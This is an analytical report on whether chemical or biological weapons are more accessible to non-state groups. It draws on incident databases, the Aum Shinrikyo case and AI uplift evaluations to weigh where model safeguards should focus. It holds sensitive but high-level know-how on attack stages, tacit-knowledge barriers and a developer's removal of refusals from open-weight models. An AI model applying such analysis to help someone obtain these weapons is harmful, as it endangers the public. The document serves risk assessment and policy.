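# Chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups: which are easier to obtain, and where AI safeguards should focus

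## What are chemical and biological weapons, and what makes one more accessible than the other?

Chemical weapons harm people by poisoning them, and biological weapons harm them by causing disease. Several governments ran programmes for both in the twentieth century. Non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without any government's authority, have also tried to obtain both. They range from lone attackers to organisations that held territory. A newer worry is that AI chatbots could help such people. Developers of the most capable models and the government institutes that assess them now treat an AI-enabled chemical or biological attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

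Developers can test for and guard against only a limited number of threats. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested how far an AI model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and needed dozens of specialists to grade the plans. Few developers will do that often, so they have to decide whether to worry more about the weapon that is easier to get or the one that could kill more people.

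AI developers have not settled on one answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives biological evidence on an AI model called Beam that covers its knowledge, its performance on multi-step tasks, its refusals and a trial with human users, while the chemical evidence is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of medium-sized models, assumes an attacker working at home and leaves biological weapons out of its tests because making and keeping them takes specialised equipment, though it adds that such tests do matter for the most capable models. Prioritising by the possible number of deaths, rather than by what one person could manage, would put biology first.

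### Poisons, germs and the toxins in between

*What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a chemical weapon as a chemical used to cause intentional death or harm through its toxic properties. The OPCW carries out the global ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which covers every toxic chemical and every precursor for making one, unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. An ordinary industrial product can therefore be a chemical weapon or a cleaning supply, depending on what its holder intends to do with it.

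This definition covers two groups of substances. The first is chemicals that armies developed for war, which the OPCW classifies by their effect on the body: choking agents, blister agents, blood agents, and nerve agents such as sarin and VX. The second is industrial chemicals used to cause harm. Chlorine belongs to both groups. Factories worldwide use it and it is on none of the treaty's control lists, but attackers have also used it as a weapon, as the OPCW notes in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

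Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, separates terrorism with toxic materials of any kind from terrorism with warfare agents, which armies selected for their own missions. Armies used or stockpiled only about 70 chemicals in the twentieth century, and each was a compromise between toxicity and practical needs such as storage. A terrorist group has no particular reason to want that compromise and would find it technically very difficult to copy. Industrial chemicals may therefore be accessible to non-state groups, while nerve agents are much less so.

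Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that organisms make, to cause disease or death. Some of these organisms, such as the smallpox virus, spread from person to person, so an outbreak can grow far beyond the people the attacker reached. Others, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, infect the people exposed to them but almost never spread further. Contagion is the main reason the worst biological attack would be so much worse than the worst chemical one. *Biological weapons*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), says that such diseases would not stay within national borders. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states (190, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*) to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification.

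Toxins are hard to classify as chemical or biological. A toxin is a poison that an organism produces, such as ricin, which comes from the castor bean plant. Toxins are not alive and cannot reproduce, so they affect only those exposed to them, a point that a United Nations legal text takes from an arms control lexicon. In how it causes harm, ricin is therefore closer to sarin than to smallpox.

Both treaties cover toxins. The chemical treaty covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin" (text published by OPCW), and the biological treaty covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" (quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*). Crowley and Dando (2023), in *Lost in the Gap*, argue that this overlap has weakened protection, because officials who implement one treaty can leave toxins to those who implement the other.

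The same ambiguity affects statistics. Gupta and colleagues count ricin as biological. Reclassifying it as chemical would reduce the number of biological plots and change the mix of those that remain. When someone describes biological weapons as "easy", it is worth checking whether their example is a toxin.

### Four questions inside one word

Strictly speaking, accessibility is the likelihood that a given actor who tries to obtain and use a working weapon will succeed. People also use the word to cover several other matters, so it is better to ask four questions separately: how many actors try, how many of those use an agent, how many cause a mass-casualty attack (at least 100 people killed or injured), and how bad the worst case is. The share of recorded plots that reach the second stage, use of an agent, is called the conversion rate.

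One weapon can lead on the first three questions and the other on the fourth. Here is an example with invented numbers for the same stretch of years:

| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 200 | 40 |
| Groups that use an agent | 100 | 8 |
| Mass-casualty attacks | 5 | 0 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

Weapon A is clearly more accessible, since half of the groups that try it manage to use it, compared with a fifth for B. Suppose that A's hundred attacks killed 1,000 people in total, and that every attempt at B carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of the worst case, which would kill a million. The expected toll of forty attempts at B is then 40 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000, or 4,000 deaths, four times the toll of A. Yet there is a more than 99 per cent chance that none of the forty attempts leads to the worst case, and the record for B would then contain only a handful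 of weak attacks.

If the chance is instead 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 400, which is lower than A's. Forty attempts without a catastrophe are too few to show which chance is right. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, they rule out only a chance above roughly 7 per cent per attempt, which is hundreds of times larger than either figure. The incident record therefore provides a lot of evidence on the first two questions, some on the third and very little on the fourth. Chemical weapons are well ahead on the first two in that record.

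The number of attempts to obtain a weapon depends on how much groups want it as well as how hard it is to get. A group that believes a weapon is out of reach doesn't try, so it never appears in the data as a failure.

Zanders made a related criticism of the threat assessments of the 1990s. By grouping chemical, biological and nuclear weapons together as "weapons of mass destruction", analysts combined the plausibility of a chemical attack with the destructive power of a nuclear one. Biological weapons, which fall between the two, came to be seen as both easy to get and able to kill on a huge scale. He thought analysts made too little distinction between what is possible and what is likely. That is a fair objection to treating the worst case as a forecast, but it does not show that a developer may ignore the worst case because, as with Weapon B, an unlikely attack can still account for most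 of the expected harm.

### Stages, skills and kinds of attacker

An attack has four broad stages: acquisition, production, preparation and delivery. Gupta and colleagues divide it more finely. Their experts graded each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, then judged the plan as a whole. The whole plan is much less likely to succeed than any single stage. If an attacker has an even chance at each of four stages, and the stages are independent, all four succeed about 6 per cent of the time. Help that makes one stage certain doubles the chance of success to 12.5 per cent, but most attempts still fail.

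Attackers are held back at each stage partly by a lack of information and partly by a lack of skill. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and which written instructions do not fully convey. A baker, for example, learns how dough should feel by handling it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that the lack of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill remains a significant barrier for non-experts, even where AI makes information easier to find. Nicolò Miotto, in the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024), attributes the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks to a lack of tacit knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo was the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995.

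Others think the barrier is lower than it looks. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can get further than experts expect, but it comes from chemistry, and the dispute is about how well it applies to growing and handling living organisms. Brent and McKelvey also cite past efforts to write down the steps of biological work, which are more directly relevant.

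How much this matters depends on who is trying. A lone novice has little training in the relevant science and nobody to ask. An organised group can divide the labour, recruit specialists and pay for premises. A trained insider has professional skill and legitimate access to a laboratory or to controlled materials. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help each differently. Lone actors gain information and help with troubleshooting but still have to do the physical work, whereas groups can turn information into operations because they pool skills and infrastructure. Insiders can get round verification and monitoring, and safeguards on the model do less to stop them.

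Which of the two weapons is more accessible can depend on the actor. Industrial chemicals seem far more accessible than any pathogen to an untrained person working at home, but the opposite might well be true for a disaffected microbiologist.

Researchers disagree about which actors to test. Gupta and colleagues restricted their chemical and biological trials to people who had taken at least one college-level course in the subject but had not completed a degree in it. They reason that people with less training could not act on the advice and people with more already have the knowledge, so testing either group would not show whether a model newly enables anyone. Chan and colleagues are less sure about the upper limit. Users with some university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. For well-resourced groups with expert staff,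 even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Findings about novices are useful, but they should not be assumed to apply to these other two groups.

### What a language model adds

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and follows instructions. It can explain a paper or find the mistake in a plan, and it can operate other software if connected to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some experts argue that developing a chemical or biological weapon is somewhat easier with such systems than with internet access alone.

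Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability beyond what public tools already give. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines this baseline as open documents, search engines and ordinary software. A model that repeats an encyclopaedia entry therefore provides almost no uplift, however alarming the entry. A confident wrong answer doesn't either, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. The word "uplift" presumes an improvement a little, and the evidence does not always show one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label partly for this reason.

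The baseline also changes as new models are released. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developer describes the model's contribution to biological weapons as "immaterial" compared with that of a similar open-weight model. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can run or alter it and its developer cannot recall it. The finding might have been different if the comparison had been with a search engine. If every new model is only slightly better than the last one released, each developer can truthfully report no uplift while the help available to attackers keeps growing.

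Uplift also depends on a model's capability and willingness. Capability is what the model could contribute if it did not refuse, and willingness is how far the deployed model complies with a harmful request. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), capability limits how much help the model can give, and its guardrails and disposition determine how much of that help reaches the user. Developers lower willingness with safeguards: they train the model to refuse, add classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), check who holds an account and monitor use.

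A model's capability and its tendency to refuse can vary independently. A very capable model that reliably refuses gives an attacker little help. *Apertus 1.5* describes the reverse case, in which the model does not refuse but is not very capable. The team removed the refusals from versions of its model, and these versions produced realistic-looking recipes. In the cases the team examined, no recipe was sufficient on its own for assembly at home or went beyond what is on the web. The developer of an open-weight model cannot count on refusals at all, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them. If they succeed, the model's capability is the only limit left.

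A model that refused every request about these weapons would also withhold legitimate help. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make antidotes and vaccines. Developers have to decide subject by subject how much legitimate help to give up, and for that they need to measure both a model's ability to help make a weapon and its willingness to do so. Beam's chemistry test covers only part of that ability. A higher score shows that the model knows more of the benchmark's material, but not whether it could help anyone make a weapon or would agree to try.

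## How often have non-state groups tried each, and how often did they succeed?

The main public record of such plots and attacks is the Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compile it entirely from public sources. Markus Binder and Gary Ackerman introduced it in *Pick Your POICN* (2021), when it held 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Events range from abandoned plots to completed attacks. Each must be deliberate, involve violence or the threat of it, and be the work of people acting independently of a state. START excludes purely criminal acts.

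Gupta and colleagues used POICN to find out how often real plots had succeeded, for comparison with the plans in their trial. They counted only plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. This excluded "protoplots", such as when police found a laptop with information on dangerous pathogens but no other sign of a plan, and cases where people had a weapon but apparently meant only to threaten with it.

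| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Plots with apparent intent to release an agent | 387 | 89 |
| Plots in which attackers used an agent | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| Plots with at least 100 casualties | 11 (2.8%) | 0 |

There were about four times as many chemical plots as biological ones, and about nine times as many chemical uses. The gap in uses is wider because chemical plots were also about twice as likely to end in use (4.35 × 2.14 ≈ 9.3). The number of plots, which reflects demand as well as difficulty, is the larger factor.

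The conversion rates differ by 29 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 19 to 40), and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If both weapons had the same underlying rate, a gap this wide would occur less than once in a million tries. That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats every plot as independent, when some groups account for many plots each.

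Chemical plots led to eleven mass-casualty attacks (at least 100 casualties) and biological plots to none, but chance could explain that difference. If biological plots had the chemical rate of 2.8 per cent, 89 plots would produce 2.5 such attacks on average, with about an 8 per cent chance of none (0.972^89 ≈ 0.08). The evidence is weaker still if we count only plots that reached use. Eleven of the 214 chemical uses, or 5.1 per cent, were mass-casualty attacks, and at that rate 23 biological uses would have about a 30 per cent chance of producing none. Four of the biological plots did cause ten or more casualties.

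### Later editions of the same database

It is unclear which edition Gupta and colleagues used. After exclusions, their chemical, biological and radiological plots add up to 518, but the edition they cite has only 517 events in total. They may have used a later edition, or counted a plot twice when it involved two kinds of agent.

This hardly affects the rates, because a later edition gives similar ones. Binder's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (2025) lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Chemical agents featured in 76.9 per cent of them and biological agents in 22.3 per cent, with 51 events involving both. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 83.5 per cent used a chemical agent and 9.9 per cent a biological one. This means that about 237 of the 456 chemical events (52 per cent) were attacks or attempted attacks, compared with 28 of the 132 biological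 events (21 per cent). Binder included some vague plots that Gupta and colleagues dropped, and counted attempted attacks along with completed ones, so the two sets of figures should not match exactly.

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a database of 565 events from 1990 to 2020. The database has a different name, but START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal* describes it as the online version of POICN, so the paper's results are not an independent check on the other two counts.

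The paper reports 434 events involving chemical agents and 123 involving biological ones, counting events that involved both in each total. It gives the chemical total in words as "three hundred thirty-four", but 434 is correct, because it also reports 965 deaths at 2.22 per event, which works out at about 434 events.

Those chemical events killed 965 people and injured 7,540, while the biological events killed 19 and injured 59. The published figures of 2.22 deaths "per attack" for chemical weapons and 0.15 for biological weapons were calculated by dividing by all events, including plots that never became attacks. If the same share of events were attacks as in Binder's edition, the figures are closer to 4 deaths per chemical attack and 0.7 per biological attack. On that assumption, chemical attacks were about six times as deadly on average, rather than fourteen times.

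Tin and colleagues also counted total fatalities. Binder counted only deaths from the agents and found 546, over a longer period. Most of the difference is probably people who died by other means in the same attacks, such as the blast of a bomb that also contained a chemical. Binder says the real number of deaths from the agents is probably higher, because there was too little public information on deaths in 28 of the attacks. He knew of 65 attacks in which the agent killed someone, which is 23 per cent of the 284, not the 31.3 per cent he gives. Even if the agent killed someone in all 28 unclear cases, it killed nobody in about two-thirds of the attacks.

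### The fall after 2016

*Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, using 353 chemical incidents from the Global Terrorism Database. START also built this database, but it covers all kinds of terrorism and has different rules for what to include. It leaves out plots that never became attacks, so it can't be used to calculate the share of plots that did.

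The study fitted one trend line to the yearly counts up to 2015 and another to those from 2016 onwards. Incidents rose over the first period, peaked at 32 in 2016 and then fell to three to five a year by 2020–2021. The second line was likely to slope downwards because it starts at the peak and has only six points. Still, the fall seems real, because Binder found that 2017 was the last year with more than ten events of any type, including plots.

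Castro-Delgado and colleagues suggest that better intelligence, earlier detection and international pressure on terrorist groups may explain the fall. They doubt that the pandemic explains it, since the decline began well before. Binder attributes the 2014 to 2017 peak to the Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that then held territory in Iraq and Syria. This fits the other study, in which 2016 and 2017 alone account for 49 per cent of the incidents in the Middle East and North Africa over half a century. The fall may therefore reflect the collapse of the Islamic State's campaign more than any change in how hard chemical weapons are to obtain.

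The two sources differ on the years before that. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found a rising trend up to 2015, while Binder describes a general decline in events of all kinds since about 2000. Their different inclusion rules produce different trends, so I would not put much weight on either as a forecast.

The casualty figures in the 1970–2021 study are not usable because they contradict each other. The study gives a total of 44 deaths and 996 injuries for all 353 incidents, including 7 deaths and 500 injuries for Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo. But its table lists one incident with 200 deaths and another with 5,500 injuries. The second involved a nerve agent and is probably the Tokyo attack.

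The averages in that table cannot be right either. It gives a mean of 0.68 injuries for incidents involving nerve agents. There were about 47 of these, so one attack with 5,500 injuries would push the mean above 100. The text says that 68 per cent of these incidents caused injuries, so the column is probably mislabelled and shows the share of incidents with any injury. The paper also gives the success rate as 78 per cent in one place and over 90 per cent in another. The yearly counts do not depend on any of these numbers.

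### Crude poisons and ricin

Most chemical plots did not involve the weapons that armies stockpiled. Of the 434 chemical events that Tin and colleagues counted, 157 (36 per cent) involved an unidentified poison or chemical. Sarin, mustard gas and VX together made up 12 per cent. Even that may be too high, because START recorded the agent that a group intended to use, which was not always the one it ended up with.

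Castro-Delgado and colleagues put nerve agents at 13 per cent, but that category also includes organophosphates, a family of chemicals that includes many pesticides. The 55 per cent conversion rate therefore mainly reflects cruder poisons, and it is very weak evidence of how often a group that wants a nerve agent will get one.

Some of the chemical attacks used substances that were barely weapons. Tin and colleagues list 26 events involving butyric acid, which is known mostly for its smell. Binder lists 22 events by anti-abortion extremists, all of them attacks, and the two sets probably overlap. Such attacks raise the conversion rate but are weak evidence of an ability to kill. The effect is small, though, since removing 22 successful plots from the chemical figures would lower the rate from 55 to 53 per cent.

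The biological total has a different problem, which is that about half of it is toxins. Tin and colleagues counted 51 events involving ricin and 13 involving botulinum toxin among their 123 biological events. Moving them to the chemical column changes the comparison considerably:

| How toxins are classified | Chemical events | Biological events | Chemical events per biological event |
|---|---|---|---|
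| Ricin and botulinum toxin as biological | 434 | 123 | 3.5 |
| Ricin as chemical | 485 | 72 | 6.7 |
| Ricin and botulinum toxin as chemical | 498 | 59 | 8.4 |

The last two ratios are slightly too high if some of the toxin events also involved a chemical, because those events were already in the chemical column. The ratios could be no lower than 6.0 and 7.4.

The effect of reclassifying toxins on the conversion rate is harder to determine, because none of these sources gives the number of toxin plots that led to use. If about 45 of the 89 biological plots in the first table involved toxins, and none of those led to use, the other 44 plots would account for all 23 uses. Their conversion rate would be 52 per cent, nearly the same as for chemical plots.

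That is unlikely, judging by a small database of criminal cases that Binder also describes. All of its roughly 29 biological events involved toxins, and 9 (31 per cent) were attacks or attempted attacks. If toxin plots in POICN led to use at the same rate, about 9 of the 44 plots involving living organisms (20 per cent) would have led to use. This estimate is rough, and criminals may well differ from terrorists, but it suggests that counting ricin as biological makes biological weapons look somewhat easier to use than they are. Binder's main database has no attack or attempted attack since 2011 with any biological agent other than a toxin.

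### Cases outside the count

The database contains no biological mass-casualty attacks partly because it begins in 1990. In 1984 followers of the Rajneesh movement in Oregon made 751 people ill with salmonella. Adding that attack to the 89 plots would give a mass-casualty rate of 1.1 per cent, but this would be too high because any failed plots from before 1990 would still be missing.

Leaving out ordinary criminals matters more for judging what untrained people can do. Binder's criminal database has only 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, yet they killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. Of the 48 attacks, 39 used chemical agents. His separate database of individuals includes 12 people whose plots each killed five or more, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Sophisticated biological work was extremely rare, and the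 criminals who did it had inside access.

The counts also leave out plots that nobody discovered and plots that governments foiled and kept secret. Of the 32 CBRN plots that Binder knows were abandoned, 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons, and he suspects that other conventional attackers had looked into CBRN weapons first. Both conversion rates are probably too high, because attacks are more likely than failed plots to become public.

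However, the missing cases would have to be very lopsided to remove the gap between chemical and biological weapons. There would have to be about 440 unknown failed chemical plots, more than all the known chemical plots, and no unknown biological ones. Or 59 biological attacks would have to have been mistaken for natural outbreaks, compared with 23 known uses. I find neither very plausible, though an unnoticed biological attack is easier to imagine than an unnoticed chemical one.

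A better objection is that the gap reflects which groups chose each weapon. At least 122 of the 284 attacks Binder counted took place amid an active insurgency. Insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorist groups, and insurgents rarely did more than explore biological weapons. A harsh test is to remove all 122 attacks as if they were all chemical, while keeping every failed chemical plot by an insurgent group. The chemical conversion rate then falls from 52 to 34 per cent, still well above the biological rate of 21 per cent. Chemical weapons keep their lead in attempts, uses and conversion, but the size of the lead depends a lot on which groups are in the sample.

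These rates do not measure a lone novice's chance of success. Formal groups were responsible for 64 per cent of the events and individuals for only 14 per cent. Education is unknown for 393 of the 541 people in Binder's database of individuals, so the data cannot show how much training helped.

The ranking for mass-casualty attacks also remains open. None of the 89 biological plots led to one, so the biological rate could be as high as 3.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is above the chemical estimate of 2.8 per cent. A few more years of data are unlikely to settle this, because so few events now occur each year. Version 1.20 of START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* is dated to the end of 2024, but most of the events in it took place long before capable chatbots were available.

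## What do the main cases show, from Aum Shinrikyo to the Islamic State?

Individual cases help explain why groups succeeded or failed, which counts of plots don't show. The most useful case is Aum Shinrikyo, the only group known to have pursued both chemical and biological weapons on a large scale. With the same leaders and money, and in the same years, it failed with biological weapons but killed people with chemical ones.

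### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially blind acupuncturist who renamed himself Shoko Asahara, founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995, and Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) estimates 20,000 to 40,000 worldwide. One of its leaders claimed that it was worth about $1.5 billion in 1995. Its money came from donations, courses, restaurants and a computer business, as well as extortion and illegal drugs. Bleek describes spending on unconventional weapons in the millions of dollars, which is a lot for a terrorist group but far less than Aum's claimed worth.

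Aum also attracted graduates. A 1995 US Senate staff report lists a former space-agency engineer among the leaders. The chief scientist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. Most of the scientists were young and inexperienced, according to Olson, and the cult had little success recruiting biologists.

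Asahara had been predicting an apocalypse since 1985. He and his followers ran for parliament in 1990, spending millions but winning hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation changed the cult's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it.

Aum Shinrikyo started with biological weapons. In 1990 the cult released what it believed was botulinum toxin, a bacterial nerve poison, near Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill and the authorities did not notice. That autumn the police, who knew nothing about the weapons, arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum expected a raid and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities.

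Aum resumed its biological work in 1992, this time with the bacterium that causes anthrax, and released the product in Tokyo the following year. Neighbours complained about the smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. More attempts with botulinum toxin failed in 1993. Asahara also led 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), supposedly on a medical mission, to look for samples of the Ebola virus. A last biological attack on the subway, in March 1995, failed because the member responsible deliberately left out the agent.

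Aum's five years of work with the two bacteria caused no known casualties, though Olson says doctors may have missed some or attributed them to other causes. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a harmful form of either bacterium.

The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. In 1993 Asahara told his leaders to research sarin, according to *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice. The cult built a plant that Olson describes as crude by industrial standards but designed to produce sarin on a nearly military scale. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at three judges who were about to rule on a property dispute. The judges survived, but eight other people died.

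On 20 March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin on five Tokyo underground trains during the morning rush hour. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, had heard that police might raid it and hoped the attack would prevent this. The police raided the cult within two days. Japan executed Asahara and other former members in July 2018.

Casualty counts for the two attacks vary a lot. The ones used here come from *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, which gives 8 dead and about 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. The ministry took its Matsumoto figure from trial records and its Tokyo figure from the number of victims who received state benefits. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives about 660 injured in Matsumoto and cites 6,226 people who reported injuries to the Tokyo police. The Tokyo death toll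 is now 14, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) and Kyodo's *Survivors, relatives mark 31 years since sarin gas attack on Tokyo subway* (2026).

Far fewer people were seriously poisoned. Tokyo hospitals admitted 493 of the 3,227 people who came to them, or about 15 per cent, according to the National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024), and much of the pressure on the hospitals came from people with psychological symptoms. Both attacks still count as mass-casualty attacks by the ministry's figures.

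One error in the incident data probably came from confusing the Tokyo attack with the one in Matsumoto. The 7 deaths and 500 injuries that Castro-Delgado and colleagues give for Tokyo match Olson's early figures for Matsumoto.

The National Academies count ten chemical attacks by Aum between 1990 and 1995. Most were attempts to kill particular people, and most of those failed. The ministry lists a man in Osaka whom members murdered with VX in December 1994, although Bleek writes that the cult's assassination attempts with agents other than sarin never succeeded. The Osaka murder brings the ministry's count of deaths from chemical weapons to 22.

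### Recipes and hands-on skill

Until 2011 very little was known about the biological programme, because Japanese investigators had concentrated on the weapon that caused casualties. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, filled much of the gap by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the study. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues added further analysis in a second edition in December 2012.

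Their main conclusion was that chemical weapons are likely to be more accessible than biological ones to groups that want to kill many people. At the study's launch, described in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributed the difference to skill. A chemist with the right training can follow a recipe using familiar substances, but with bacteria, he said, "you need to have a hands-on feel". Miotto also blamed a lack of this tacit knowledge for Aum's biological failures.

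Tsuchiya's degree was in the right branch of chemistry, but Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist, and both agents Aum seriously pursued depended on bacteria. The chemists could also buy what they needed on the open market at the time. The biologists had to find a dangerous organism, and Bleek reports that the cult avoided legitimate collections because it feared investigators could trace an order. The biological programme therefore lacked materials as well as skill. The two problems are hard to separate, because a more experienced team might have realised sooner that it had nothing dangerous.

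The CNAS study also offers a rule of thumb, quoted in the Fox News article *Study*, that conventional bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum took longer. Asahara ordered the sarin research in 1993, and the first sarin attack on the ministry's list, an attempt to murder a lawyer, took place in May 1994. Trained chemists with plenty of money therefore needed at least months. The biologists had not succeeded after five years, including interruptions. The case fits the rule's order of difficulty, but the times look too short for making a nerve agent or a pathogen that can kill many people.

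Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprinted the summary of the CNAS study, which describes a trade-off between secrecy and skill. A small leadership group did most of the important work, which kept the programmes secret but prevented the cult from using its other members' skills. Any group that wants chemical or biological weapons is likely to face the same choice.

Aum's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a programme, but it gave control to people with poor judgement. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, and few people could correct them, so a failing project could continue for years.

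Failure did not discourage Aum Shinrikyo. Accidents happened repeatedly in both its chemical and biological programmes, and one member nearly drowned in a tank of supposed botulinum toxin but showed no sign of poisoning afterwards. Danzig compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which a run of empty chambers is little guide to whether the next is loaded. This is a good reason not to dismiss a group for ridiculous early attempts, but it does not mean that persistence usually works, because groups that persisted and got nowhere attract much less study.

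Danzig's team called the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax". According to a newspaper column quoted by Wittes, no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. The National Academies report that about four months after the Matsumoto attack, tests found a sarin breakdown product in soil from outside the sarin building. Investigators also learned that Aum had bought large amounts of the relevant chemicals, but they still did not confront the cult, largely because the law protected registered religious groups. The Los Angeles Times (2001) concluded that most of the clues had been right in front of the authorities.

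Even so, the limited policing had a large effect. The 1990 arrests were over a land deal, but they stopped both programmes, and the biological work did not resume until 1992. A group under serious investigation would have far less time for trial and error than Aum had.

### How much one case can prove

Aum's success with chemical but not biological weapons is, by itself, weak evidence that chemical weapons are easier to make. If the two were equally hard, a group that succeeded with only one would still have an even chance of succeeding with the chemical one. The case has more weight only because the interviews provide reasons for the difference, and those reasons might apply to other groups.

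The most serious objection to the inference is Endo's training. He was a virologist working on bacteria, while Aum's chemical work had an organic chemist. With an experienced bacteriologist and a chemist from the wrong field, the results might have been reversed. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS research, thinks Aum's struggles had as much to do with bungling as with the inherent difficulty of biological weapons, and warns that later groups may be more competent.

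He also gives the best reply to this objection, which is that the biological program had more problems than it took to make it fail. Even if the cult had obtained a dangerous organism, it would probably have had trouble growing it. Members would then almost certainly have infected themselves, and few other people would have fallen ill. A better-qualified leader might have solved one or two of these problems, but probably not all of them. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* similarly concludes that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than many accounts suggest.

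Aum was good at recruiting scientists and engineers but not biologists, which may be partly why it chose Endo. If people with the right biological experience are rarer, or less willing to join such a group, that would help explain why biological weapons are less accessible. One cult's recruitment is weak evidence for this, however, since Aum might have appealed more to engineers.

Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, drew a more alarming lesson. In Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011), he argued that only luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics prevented much greater harm, and that such attacks are hard but far from impossible. He is right about the last point, as the sarin attacks prove for chemical weapons. But Aum was also lucky that the police mostly left it alone for years, and it still failed with every biological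 agent it tried. Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

On a more sceptical view, Aum's chemical programme gave it the means to cause panic but never a true weapon of mass destruction. Aum had trained scientists, enormous wealth and a purpose-built plant, yet when it released a nerve agent in crowded, enclosed trains, 13 people died. Tucker (2000), in *Toxic Terror*, accepts that the attack showed such weapons were within the technical reach of sophisticated groups, but he thinks a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in a nightclub in Orlando, more than twice as many as Aum killed with all its chemical weapons.

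The CNAS study concluded almost the opposite, that the chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested. The circumstances give this some support. The sarin plant had been out of service since an accident the previous summer, and Asahara rushed the attack to get ahead of a police raid, so the death toll is a poor measure of what the group might have done with more time.

The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what Aum could make and the other how much harm it did. Danzig's team also found that the cult had great difficulty using either kind of weapon effectively. The low death toll makes chemical weapons look less formidable, but it does not make biological ones look any easier. It is also a reason not to treat the Tokyo attack as a sign that ordinary groups can obtain nerve agents. The National Academies call Aum's capability remarkable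 because production on that scale would normally require state backing.

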